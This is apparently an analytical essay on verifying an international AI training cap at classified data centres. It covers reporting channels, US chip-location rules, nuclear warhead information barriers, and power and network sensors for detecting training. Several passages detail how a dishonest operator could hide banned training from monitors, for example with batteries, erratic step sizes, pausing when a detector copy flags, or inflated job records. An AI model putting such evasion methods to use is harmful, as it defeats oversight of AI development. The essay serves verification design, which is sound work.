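Most reporting mechanisms need a two-way connection, because the inspector's random number has to reach the chip and the signed report has to come back. Licences, firmware updates and the correct time may also have to come from outside. A location check is even more demanding, because the reply must arrive within milliseconds. Sensors attached outside the chips would also need a way to send out their readings. A classified network has no connection that could carry any of this.

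An agency could replace live reporting in three ways, which it might combine:

| Method | How the report reaches inspectors | Typical delay | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way link | A transmitter inside sends light along a fibre to a receiver outside, and nothing can return | Seconds to minutes | A dishonest processor could hide secrets in the messages |
| Readings carried out by hand | An official checks a signed statement and takes it out on paper or a disc | Days or weeks | A banned run may finish before anyone reads the statement |
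| Periodic visits | Inspectors read the stored records and check the seals inside the building | Months | Foreigners have to enter, and violations may go unnoticed for longer |

Agencies already use one-way links, but usually to bring data into a secret network. Sending data out is more dangerous, so security officials would probably prefer that the readings be carried by hand as short statements. They could read each statement before it left and withhold it if anything looked wrong. But withholding one would look suspicious, and the two governments would need rules on how quickly the agency had to replace it.

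The delay matters more for preventing violations than for recording them. A data centre with 5,000 H100s could complete a run banned by the MIRI draft in 56 hours, so a rival relying on weekly statements would at least learn that the model existed, but might do so several days after the agency had finished it. Aarne and Petrie also propose that chips log when they are switched off and that owners be required to explain the gaps, because someone might tamper with a chip while it has no power.

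Staff would have to carry data in as well as out. An official could bring in the inspectors' random numbers and any licences after the agency had scanned them. Firmware is riskier, because a rival may have helped to write it and it would control the processor that handles all of the agency's data. If the source code were public, the agency could build the firmware itself and check that the result matched the signed version. A warship at sea would need licences and updates that lasted until it returned to port.

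### American chip-location rules

The United States is close to requiring much simpler monitoring of the chips it exports. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

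In early December, congressional leaders cleared the act for inclusion in the final defence bill with minimal changes, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it, before the act could become law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades.

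The "chip security mechanism" in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the House in June 2026, is considerably weaker than a treaty mechanism. The amendment would give the Commerce Department a year to require such a mechanism on AI chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism could be regular audits at the customer's site, checks against a server at a known location, or a reliable company's statement that it could account for all its chips. The amendment does not direct the department to require kill switches or any location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware.

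Huizenga's text leaves out every chip in the United States, including those in the Pentagon's domestic data centres, so it largely avoids the need for an express exemption for defence or intelligence agencies, and it contains none. Chips for an American base abroad could apparently fall under the rules, though the department could set different requirements for different users. It could also waive the rules if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if export controls had failed to deal with competition from untracked foreign chips. The department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice.

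China would have little reason to treat the act as a step towards mutual verification. The act would have the United States track chips in other countries but none of its own. It would also require a yearly report on how the Chinese military's rocket force uses AI, including its use of American chip technology.

### How far the technology has come

Nvidia has started introducing location checks before the law requires them. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software. It has not set a start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide.

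Fleet Intelligence runs on a customer's servers and sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software can only read data from the chips. Attestation works on Nvidia's two newest generations, but not on the generation that includes the H100. Fleet Intelligence could help a cooperative company answer American auditors. It would be far less useful at a classified site, which could not connect to Nvidia's cloud and whose owner might try to deceive the inspectors.

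Hardware that could withstand a hostile government is much further away. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that strong physical security and sophisticated verification software could take several years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates that ranged from two years to never. As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly announced a guarantee processor designed jointly by the United States and China, or an enclosure that both trusted.

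Petrie and colleagues expected commercial security and American export controls to pay for much of the early work. Companies do want to protect their models from theft, but export controls have helped less than expected. The Trump administration withdrew the January 2025 export framework, which Petrie and colleagues had cited as a source of demand. The Chip Security Act would let companies comply through software or audits, so it would give them little reason to develop secure enclosures.

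In the meantime, Petrie and colleagues suggest modifying the network cards that connect existing servers to act as guarantee processors, and protecting the equipment with locks, seals and cameras. States could test such a system in civilian data centres, where mistakes would expose fewer secrets, but armed forces would probably want to see the finished version before using it. Scher and colleagues propose starting with on-site inspectors everywhere and making inspections less intrusive once built-in mechanisms are ready. Inspections of secret sites would therefore be most intrusive in the agreement's first years, when governments would trust each other least.

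## What warhead inspection shows about verdicts without secrets

An inspector at a secret data centre needs one fact, such as whether the agency running it has stayed below the compute threshold, and the agency wants to reveal nothing else. Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. They want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, or contains plutonium from one, without learning the warhead's design.

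Treaties have mostly avoided the problem by limiting missiles, submarines and bombers, which inspectors can count from outside. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors did measure neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. But Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that no state has yet tried to prove to another, under an arms control agreement, that it has dismantled a warhead. Engineers have therefore tested methods for verifying dismantlement only in laboratories and exercises, where nobody had much reason to cheat.

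### Attributes and templates

Plutonium emits gamma rays and neutrons. The energies of the gamma rays show which isotopes are present, and the number and timing of the neutrons help to show the plutonium's mass. The same readings could help a rival work out a weapon's design. According to Shea (2001), *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, American, Russian and IAEA experts considered every possible measurement method and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

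Warhead inspection can use an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a yes-or-no result. It can apply one of two tests. An attribute test checks for an agreed property, such as more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. A template test checks whether the object matches a reference item that both sides accept as genuine.

An attribute test needs no secret reference item, which is why governments preferred it at first. But the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will pass, according to Glaser, Barak and Goldston in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. If a genuine component contained 4 kilograms of plutonium, the host could remove nearly half and still pass a test for at least 2 kilograms. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*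 (2017) notes that the attributes may also be secret themselves, because negotiators have to choose ones that describe real warheads.

A template test can detect a missing kilogram and distinguish one type of warhead from another, but it is worthless if the reference item is fake. Inspectors cannot open the item to check. They could take the reference item from a deployed weapon they choose at random, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes.

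### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied how inspectors could verify plutonium and uranium from the two countries' weapons programmes. Converting the material into unclassified forms first could have taken decades, so the three parties wanted to verify intact warhead components. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, says that neither country could even declare the components' properties without breaking its own laws and the NPT.

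They settled on three attributes for plutonium: its presence, its isotopes and its mass. The device that came out of this work, the AVNG, had thresholds of more than 2 kilograms of plutonium and less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239, according to *AVNG system objectives and concept*. (Weapons plutonium contains little plutonium-240.) It worked in four steps:

1. Staff put a closed container of plutonium into the device, inside a room shielded against radio signals, and shut the door.
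2. One detector sorted gamma rays by energy to identify the isotopes, while another counted neutrons to estimate the mass.
3. A computer behind the barrier compared the results with the thresholds.
4. Lights outside showed red or green for each attribute.

The parties also wanted a "security watchdog" that would disable the equipment if anyone opened it during a measurement. American experts demonstrated this function to a Russian delegation on a similar device, according to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*. The delegation chose a sample for the Americans to measure again and then examined the equipment up close.

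VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, built the AVNG under contract with Los Alamos, as Livke, Bulatov and colleagues explain. This followed the initiative's rule that each country would manufacture and certify the equipment for its own sites. The rule protected the host's secrets, but inspectors had to rely on equipment made by the government they were checking.

The designers had several ways to reassure inspectors. In its open mode, the AVNG displayed all its readings while measuring unclassified plutonium, so inspectors could see that the detectors worked. In its secure mode, it showed only the lights. Inspectors could also study the design and have the items measured in random order. The IAEA planned to use reference samples that should pass or fail each test. These checks would expose a faulty device, but a well-rigged one might work correctly in open mode and still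 give false results in secure mode.

By 2002, new governments in Washington and Moscow had declared the initiative a success and ended it. The next step was for each state to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA, but neither did, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014). VNIIEF did not demonstrate the complete AVNG to American and Russian observers until June 2009.

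Shea had called authentication, the inspectors' check that a device is genuine and works as designed, the IAEA's most challenging task. The problem was still unsolved when the initiative ended. He and Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, nevertheless argued in 2014 that the initiative had shown the technical difficulties could be overcome. Their conclusion seems fair about protecting secrets, but too optimistic about giving inspectors a reason to trust the device's lights.

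### The British and Norwegian experiments

The United Kingdom and Norway began working together on warhead inspection in 2007, the first time a state with nuclear weapons and one without had collaborated on such research. The NPT barred Britain from sharing weapon designs with Norway. According to the UK government, the team therefore started with cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, in place of plutonium so that everyone could discuss the information barrier freely. In a June 2009 exercise in Norway, the countries swapped roles, with the British inspecting a mock Norwegian weapons facility, and field-tested two jointly designed prototypes of the barrier for the first time (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010).

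The later version was a portable, battery-powered box made from standard electronic parts. It tested only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above a threshold. The team tried it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy, and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised samples.

The engineers also wrote its software twice to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, a programming language that is fairly easy to read. But an inspector who approved the Ada code would also have to trust the compiler, the program that translates it into processor instructions. The other version was in assembly code, which is harder to read but much closer to what the processor runs.

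A 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment showed how much a good verdict depends on things outside the box. Norwegians played the inspectors on a first visit to a storage building, with managed access limiting where they could go. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes what went wrong:

- The hosts withheld the building plans, so the inspectors could not identify routes by which someone might remove material.
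- The design of the warhead containers was secret, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals or the radiation detector would work on them.
- The inspectors knew too little about the room to rule out a rigged measurement.
- Fire and explosives rules shortened their time inside and made it harder for them to talk to each other.

Both governments still concluded that foreign inspectors could enter sensitive sites without compromising national security. But they described their barrier as a research tool and warned that it would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

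### Two parties who must trust one device

The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not rigged it. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues call these requirements "seemingly contradictory" in *AVNG Authentication Features*. Engineers call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication.

The two checks conflict because whoever last had the device alone could have altered it. The host will not let the inspector take the device away after a measurement, since it may still hold secret data. If the host keeps it until the next visit, the inspector has to authenticate it again.

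Random selection can help. Kowitt and colleagues describe a scheme in which the inspecting side supplies n copies of the equipment, the host takes all but two apart, and the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. If a cheat has to rig two copies and needs both to survive, the chance of success is:

2 ÷ [n(n − 1)]

With ten copies, this is about 2%. But an inspecting state that wanted to steal a secret might need only one rigged copy to survive, and the chance of that would be 20%. The host would have to ask for far more than ten copies, or rely on other protections as well.

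### A measurement that never records the secret

An information barrier measures the secret, so it has to hide it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. The idea comes from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The method is a template test. The inspectors send neutrons through an object into a row of detectors behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts form a rough picture of the inside. To hide the picture, the host secretly exposes the detectors to neutrons beforehand, giving each one a head start equal to whatever the genuine item will block. With three detectors and a target of 1,000 counts each, the numbers might look like this:

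| Detector | Secret head start | Added by a genuine item | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 750 | 1,150 |
| 3 | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,000 |

Inspectors see only the totals. A genuine item gives 1,000 everywhere, the same as with nothing in the beam, so they learn nothing about its shape. The random variation doesn't reveal anything either, because a neutron count typically varies by about its square root, so each total varies by about 32 however much of it came from the head start. The fake's total of 1,150 is 150 above the target, nearly five times the typical variation.

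A dishonest host could prepare a head start that matched the fake. The inspectors therefore receive two sets of detectors and decide at random which to use on the reference item and which on the test item. A cheating host passes only if the inspectors happen to use each set on the object it was prepared for, a chance of one in two. The chance of passing five rounds with fresh detectors is one in 32. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth. A cheating host also risks exposing its own secrets, because uneven totals reveal where the two objects differ.

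The detectors are glass tubes of gel and need no electronics. The gel contains thousands of tiny liquid droplets, and a neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The host creates the head start by forming some bubbles beforehand, and both sides count all the bubbles from photographs.

### Results in the laboratory

A team led by Princeton researchers tried the method in 2016, using two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. They hid the cubes under an aluminium hood and placed seven bubble detectors behind them. For each arrangement they added up ten measurements. A genuine item should have produced the same total in every detector, 1,191 bubbles.

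| Cubes under the hood | Chance of totals this uneven from a genuine item |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube added | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube removed | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The method detected large differences well. The last fake was harder to detect, and it would have passed if the two sides had agreed to reject only results that a genuine item would produce less than 1% of the time. More measurements would make it easier to catch. The team used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so the experiment was a test of the principle.

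Princeton University (2016) listed three open questions: how to obtain and confirm a reference warhead, how to keep the detectors trustworthy without revealing their preloaded counts, and whether anyone could safely fire neutrons at real warheads.

Kowitt and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, have since tested real uranium with a barrier simple enough to check by hand. Its circuit has no software and about 500 ordinary components, each roughly a centimetre across, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal. A modern digital chip, by contrast, has millions of parts too small for X-ray images to show.

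The circuit counts neutrons only if they arrive in one of two short time windows. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons in the first window and few in the second, so the ratio of the two counts shows how much uranium-235 is in the beam. An extra uranium foil, whose thickness the inspectors do not know, keeps them from working out how much is in the object itself. The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a depleted uranium fake, a gap of six standard errors.

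The researchers have not yet tested a fake with the right material in the wrong shape, or worked out how to authenticate the detector, cables and power supply. They also note that scientists at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have built on similar earlier work, so China has some relevant expertise too.

### From a warhead to a data centre

Much of the warhead inspection procedure would carry over to data centres. A barrier around a data centre's records would have to meet the same two demands, and joint design, open mode and random selection would help with both. Testing might be easier than it is for warheads, because an H100 on a military base is the same product as one in a commercial data centre. Engineers could therefore try a barrier on realistic workloads, including a deliberate violation, before using it on classified records.

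An attribute test suits a cap on training, because the threshold is public and the answer is a single "yes" or "no". It would have the same weakness as the 2-kilogram test, since an agency would know it could safely stop just short of 10^24 FLOP. A template test could compare a rack of chips with a trusted rack, but it would not work for computations, because legitimate ones differ too much for any one to serve as a reference.

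The electronics are a bigger problem. Measuring neutrons takes a few hundred components, but no circuit that simple could analyse the activity of thousands of chips. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so a barrier that relied on the chips' own reports would depend on hardware that nobody can fully inspect.

Plutonium also emits radiation regardless of what its owner wants. Help Net Security points out that a model's parameters and code give off no comparable signal, although the computing that runs them leaves a measurable footprint. The owner has many more ways to alter that footprint, or a record of it, than to alter plutonium's gamma rays.

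Another difference is that a state presenting a warhead for dismantling wants to prove that the warhead is real, whereas an agency would want to prove that no banned training run exists. Nuclear inspectors have sometimes confirmed an absence. Under New START, they could use neutron detectors to check that an object on a missile was not a warhead, which was practical because a non-nuclear object emits almost no neutrons. Heat could not be used in the same way to rule out banned computing, because permitted computing also produces it.

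The greatest difference between inspecting warheads and inspecting computation is time. A verdict on a sealed warhead remains valid while the seal is intact, because the object inside stays the same. A computation changes every second, and a banned run may be over before inspectors arrive with a barrier. A permanent barrier would have to work unattended for years in the agency's own building, where staff would have plenty of time to tamper with it. Norway and the United Kingdom found that authenticating equipment and then keeping track of it was already elaborate and slow.

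Frequent verdicts could also leak information. The flat total of 1,000 is safe because inspectors can predict it, but a late or missing verdict would be unexpected and so could reveal something.

Baker argues that privacy-preserving ways to inspect AI chips would reduce states' worries about secrecy to a level that nuclear arms control has already managed. Nuclear arms control is an encouraging precedent for letting inspectors near secret sites. It is weaker evidence that states would trust a device to judge secret information, because none of the nuclear agreements depended on an information barrier.

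*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a way to track changes over time. States would exchange coded records of each warhead, possibly several times a day. Each record would be linked to the previous one, so a state could not change earlier records undetected, and cryptographic proofs would show that the records complied with the treaty. An agency could keep similar records of its computing. But inspectors who doubted a warhead's record could measure the warhead, whereas a finished computation may leave nothing except the records.

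## What sensors outside the chip reveal about a workload

An agency's records of its own computing would be more convincing if an independent instrument had measured the chips while they worked. Power meters and network monitors can do this without relying on data reported by the chips themselves. They may show whether a hall full of chips is training a model, but they cannot show what the model is for.

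### Why training looks different

Each step in training a large model typically takes about a second. The chips calculate corrections to the model, then exchange them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which calculation fills 55–80% of each step and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so thousands of them speed up and pause together. The power demand of a hall with 5,000 H100s could rise and fall by roughly a megawatt every second.

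Inference lacks the regular rhythm of training. Reading a user's prompt takes a short burst of heavy arithmetic, while generating the reply draws less power. The software constantly adds new requests and drops finished ones, so the work keeps changing. Separate servers also fluctuate independently, so their ups and downs partly cancel out. The combined fluctuation of 625 independent servers is only about 25 times that of one server (the square root of 625), whereas 625 servers training in step fluctuate 625 times as much as one.

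Simulations are harder to tell apart from training because many also alternate between calculating and exchanging data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. Some scientific programs now also contain machine learning, including two that *Minos* (2026) classifies by power use.

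Network traffic can help identify a workload. In ordinary training, servers must exchange updates to the whole model at every step. Servers answering questions mostly send and receive text, although if the model is too large for one server, they also have to pass intermediate results to each other. In many simulations, each server exchanges data mainly with those handling neighbouring parts of the simulated space.

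Thermal sensors reveal less about a workload than power meters do. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, but metal and cooling water change temperature too slowly to show a pattern that repeats once a second. Thermal sensors are more useful for checking the power meters. If the cooling system removes more heat than the metered electricity could produce, the hall has an unmetered power supply.

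### A set-up for a classified hall

Nobody has publicly demonstrated such monitoring at a secret site. For the intelligence agency with 5,000 H100s in five rooms, a system based on the proposals of Baker and colleagues and Kimpson and colleagues might work like this:

1. The inspecting side supplies power meters and clamps them around the cables that feed each room. They go between the chips and any batteries, because a battery could discharge during calculation and recharge during the exchange, leaving a flat load on the other side.
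2. Each meter takes at least two readings a second, and each reading averages the power over half a second or less.
3. Network taps on the cables between servers count how much data passes and when. Recording everything could mean storing 250 terabytes a second, and the recordings would contain the model itself.
4. The meters and taps send their readings to a sealed recorder inside the building. Neither side can open it alone.
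5. A small computer that both sides have examined searches the readings for signs of training and compares the totals with the agency's declared work.
6. An official reads the short signed result and carries it out. The raw readings stay in the recorder until both sides agree to erase them.

Kimpson and colleagues assume that inspectors see the raw power readings. An agency is very unlikely to agree to that, so the recorder has to act as an information barrier. It could be much simpler than most information barriers for computing, because five minutes of power data at two readings a second is only 600 numbers.

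Network data is harder to use. Baker and colleagues want devices that can check intercepted data against the declared work, which may require a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides help to secure. They list the design of the taps, sensors and tamper-proof enclosures as an unsolved problem. A system that only measured the amount of data would be easier to build and would expose less, but an agency could more easily fool it by sending meaningless traffic.

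### Experiments with honest users

Most early experiments had purposes unrelated to treaties. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, wanted to detect misuse of public supercomputers, such as cryptocurrency mining. Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, wanted to match computing jobs to the available electricity. Both teams used ordinary processors and standard scientific test programs.

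In *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024) studied real jobs on Summit, an American government supercomputer. Their software groups jobs by their pattern of power use and can label an unfamiliar one "unknown". That label would be useful to an inspector, but the groups describe how heavily a job uses the machine and how its power varies, not what the job is for.

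More recently, researchers have tried to detect AI training directly. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings from the chips themselves, which the chips' owner might forge. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by putting a current probe around a chip's power cables.

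| Experiment | Data | What it tried to distinguish | Result without disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copos and Peisert | One sensor on a rack of 36 servers, 50 runs of each program | Ten scientific test programs | Six identified reliably, three poorly |
| Köhler and colleagues | Wall-socket meters on one server, 200 readings a second | Known test programs, run one at a time | Average F1 score (which reflects both misses and false alarms) of 98% or 85%, depending on how the programs divided their work |
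| Karimi and colleagues | Ten-second averages from over 60,000 jobs | Groups of jobs with similar power use | New jobs sorted into known groups or "unknown" |
| Rahman and Tajdari | One reading a second from nine chip models, 1,404 runs including disguised ones | Training and everything else | 98.2% accuracy across all runs, with 3.1% false alarms |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Ten million readings a second from one H200, 930 recordings of five seconds | Training, inference and non-AI work | 97% accuracy |
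| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter readings for a whole data centre, five minutes at a time | A large training run and inference | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |

None of these experiments tested an external meter on a real hall of AI chips. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe cannot register changes slower than 34 cycles a second, while Kimpson and colleagues expect a practical facility meter to take only about ten readings a second. The two methods therefore use different parts of the signal, so success with one is weak evidence that the other would work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cautioned that good results from earlier classifiers might not carry over to frontier AI in commercial use.

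Kimpson and colleagues studied the most relevant case, but only in simulation. They based the training data on published measurements but generated the inference data with their own model, which they have not checked against real readings.

The method must also handle a rhythm that drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested. It divides five minutes of data into 36 overlapping sections, measures the strength of 23 possible rhythms in each, and searches for the strongest sequence of rhythms that changes only gradually from one section to the next. A simpler test for one fixed rhythm detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of those that drifted moderately.

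### Operators who hide training

Copos and Peisert say that they did not test users who were trying to avoid detection, and Köhler and colleagues had no reason to. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to such evasion as an unsolved problem. The same year, Scher and Thiergart judged that it would probably be difficult to classify chips' work from power readings if a well-resourced state were trying to prevent it. They thought it might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples. Instead of sharing its code, the agency running a secret site could train and run public models while the meters recorded, although its own software might draw power differently.

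All three of the 2026 experiments tested deception. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving their detector after each. In the last round, the evader had a copy of the detector and could pause training whenever the copy indicated that it was likely to be detected. Such tactics hid up to 94% of the training. After the researchers had trained the detector on some of these tactics, it caught 43–87% of the training hidden by the others. When training used several chips, the detector caught at least 99.6%.

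Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising a workload on a single chip. The hardest to detect mixed ordinary inference with occasional training of a small set of added parameters. A detector not trained on this disguise caught 48–88% of cases, depending on the model. Adding a rule that flagged the brief dip in power when the chip updates the parameters raised that to at least 98%. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of inference, so it might produce similar readings even at an honest company.

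Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of changing the training schedule, and only one hid most of the five-minute periods. In that one, the operator varied the amount of work in each step so widely that the rhythm broke up. The best version hid 73% of the periods, but inspectors could still catch 87% of runs by combining a whole day's results. Nearly all the other runs would have escaped however long the inspectors watched. A large enough battery could also hide the rhythm if it were between the meter and the chips.

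An operator who disguises a workload needs more time or more chips to finish it. Gargiulo and Kulp's four methods reduced training speed by 28–69%, and a method that halves the speed doubles the time or the number of chips needed. The best disguise in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation needed 93% more computation to produce an equally good model, although they measured this on a model with only 30 million parameters.

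A state might well accept that slowdown. With 5,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 108 hours instead of 56. The same percentage slowdown matters more when the ban's compute threshold is higher, because the run is already long. Training with 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would take about 226 days instead of 117, which gives a whistleblower or a foreign intelligence service far more time to expose it.

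### Why most alarms could be false

A detector can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because violations are rare. Suppose that inspectors make 1,000 checks a year and that only one of them coincides with a real violation. If the detector is right 99% of the time, whether or not the chips are training, they should expect:

true alarms = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false alarms = 999 × 0.01 = 9.99

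That is about ten false accusations for each true one, so an alarm would have a 9% chance of being correct. With Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.1%, there would be about 31 false accusations.

Continuous monitoring in five-minute periods means about 105,000 checks per meter each year, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce more than 1,000 false alarms from a single meter. Kimpson and colleagues reduce that number by combining the periods in each day, with a target of one false alarm per 1,000 innocent days. Even at that rate, inspectors watching 100 halls would get about 36 false alarms a year.

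A second, independent check would help much more than a slightly better detector. If the second check was also 99% accurate, alarms from both would be right about 91% of the time. In the earlier example of two states that both preferred to comply, each needed to be about 86% confident in the other. After one alarm, a state would still be 91% confident that its rival was innocent, but after two it would be only 9% confident. An agreement should therefore require a second check before anyone makes an accusation.

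The second check has to rely on different evidence, because innocent work that causes a false alarm on one sensor could do the same on a similar one. Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of inference, non-AI programs and even a chip's power controls can produce a regular rhythm. Inspectors could keep a list of the harmless rhythms at each site, but an agency that knew the list could adjust its training to match one.

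Power monitoring would also flag lawful training, because the rhythm of the power draw shows that training is probably happening but not whether it will exceed the compute threshold. Total energy use puts an upper limit on the amount of computation, though Kimpson and colleagues consider that limit weak against a dishonest operator. Power monitoring is therefore much better suited to a hall whose owner has promised to run only inference than to one where small training runs are allowed.

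### What the same readings tell a rival

A rival could learn a site's approximate capacity from its highest power use. A sudden increase in power use at night might mean a crisis had begun, and a sharp fall might mean the agency's computers had failed and it could not process new intelligence. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a year of data from Summit, with more than 100 measurements a second from each server, alongside records of 840,000 jobs and 250,000 chip failures. A foreign intelligence service would not have the job records, so it would have to match the readings to known events.

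More detailed measurements reveal more about a workload. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover an AI model's design, and other research that reconstructed users' text from how a model divided up its work. A meter for a whole room would reveal much less than a probe beside one chip. But the length of a training step depends partly on the model's size and the type of hardware, so even the step timing that inspectors need contains some information about the model.

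Making the readings less detailed is a poor compromise if they leave the site:

| What leaves the site | What inspectors could check | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings a second, sent at once | The training rhythm and total energy use | Capacity, daily activity, failures and perhaps something about the model |
| One-second averages, sent at once | Total energy use, but only about a third of training runs | Capacity, daily activity and failures |
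| Hourly totals | A rough limit on the amount of computation | Capacity, the pace of work in a crisis and long failures |
| Monthly totals, a month late | Whether energy use fits the declared number of chips | Average activity |
| A weekly yes-or-no result | Whether the recorder found signs of training | Little else, if the recorder is secure |

Averaging the readings enough to protect the agency would also remove the detail inspectors need. Inspectors need to see changes that happen within a second, while a rival watching for signs of a crisis needs only changes from hour to hour. The recorder should therefore store the detailed readings and release only the result of analysing them.

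The recorder may not need to store the overall power level. Kimpson and colleagues' method compares the strength of each possible rhythm with the typical strength of the others at the same moment, so it ignores slow changes in total power use. Engineers could filter out those changes before the recorder stored anything, which would hide much of the agency's daily activity. But inspectors would lose the energy totals that help them check the declared number of chips, and the remaining fluctuations might still show when the hall was busy.

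Delaying the release of sensor readings protects some secrets better than others. A month-old reading comes too late to warn a rival of an attack, but years of old readings could still expose the agency's habits. A month's delay matters little to inspectors if a banned run takes several years, but a run that takes 56 hours would finish weeks before they saw any readings from it.

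## Proving that a banned computation did not happen

A sensor that detects training cannot show that a site has complied if small training runs are lawful there. The intelligence agency with 5,000 H100s would have to show that none of its work added up to a banned run. It could prove that it had done a particular job with the records of that job alone, but to prove that it had not done one, it would have to account for everything its chips did, because the banned run could have taken place in any hours it left out.

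### Accounting for every chip-hour

An inspector could write the account in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is the use of one chip for one hour:

capacity = declared work + verified idle time + unexplained remainder

Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the entries, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. With invented figures, the account for a small cluster of 100 H100s over one year might look like this:

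| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity (100 chips × 8,760 hours) | 876,000 |
| Declared work that inspectors accept | 700,000 |
| Verified idle time | 120,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 56,000 |

At its peak speed, an H100 performs about 7.2×10^18 operations an hour, so the 56,000 unexplained chip-hours could hide at most 4×10^23 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, needs about 139,000 chip-hours, so the cluster passes. But a cheat can pause a run and resume it later, so inspectors have to carry the unexplained hours forward. After three years like this one, there would be enough for a banned run.

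The share of its time that a site can leave unexplained falls as the site grows:

| H100s | Share of a year's capacity needed for 10^24 FLOP | Share needed for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | Out of reach |
| 5,000 | 0.3% | Out of reach |
| 100,000 | 0.016% | 16% |
| 1 million | 0.0016% | 1.6% |

Under the low limit, the agency would have to explain 99.7% of its chip time. Chips are easy to count as idle if they are switched off behind a seal, but harder if they are switched on and waiting for work, as many will be at any moment.

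The agency could also overstate how long its declared jobs took. If a job took 60 hours and the agency declared 100, it would have 40 hours for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to estimate how fast a given cluster could have done each job, but they list making this estimate as an unsolved problem.

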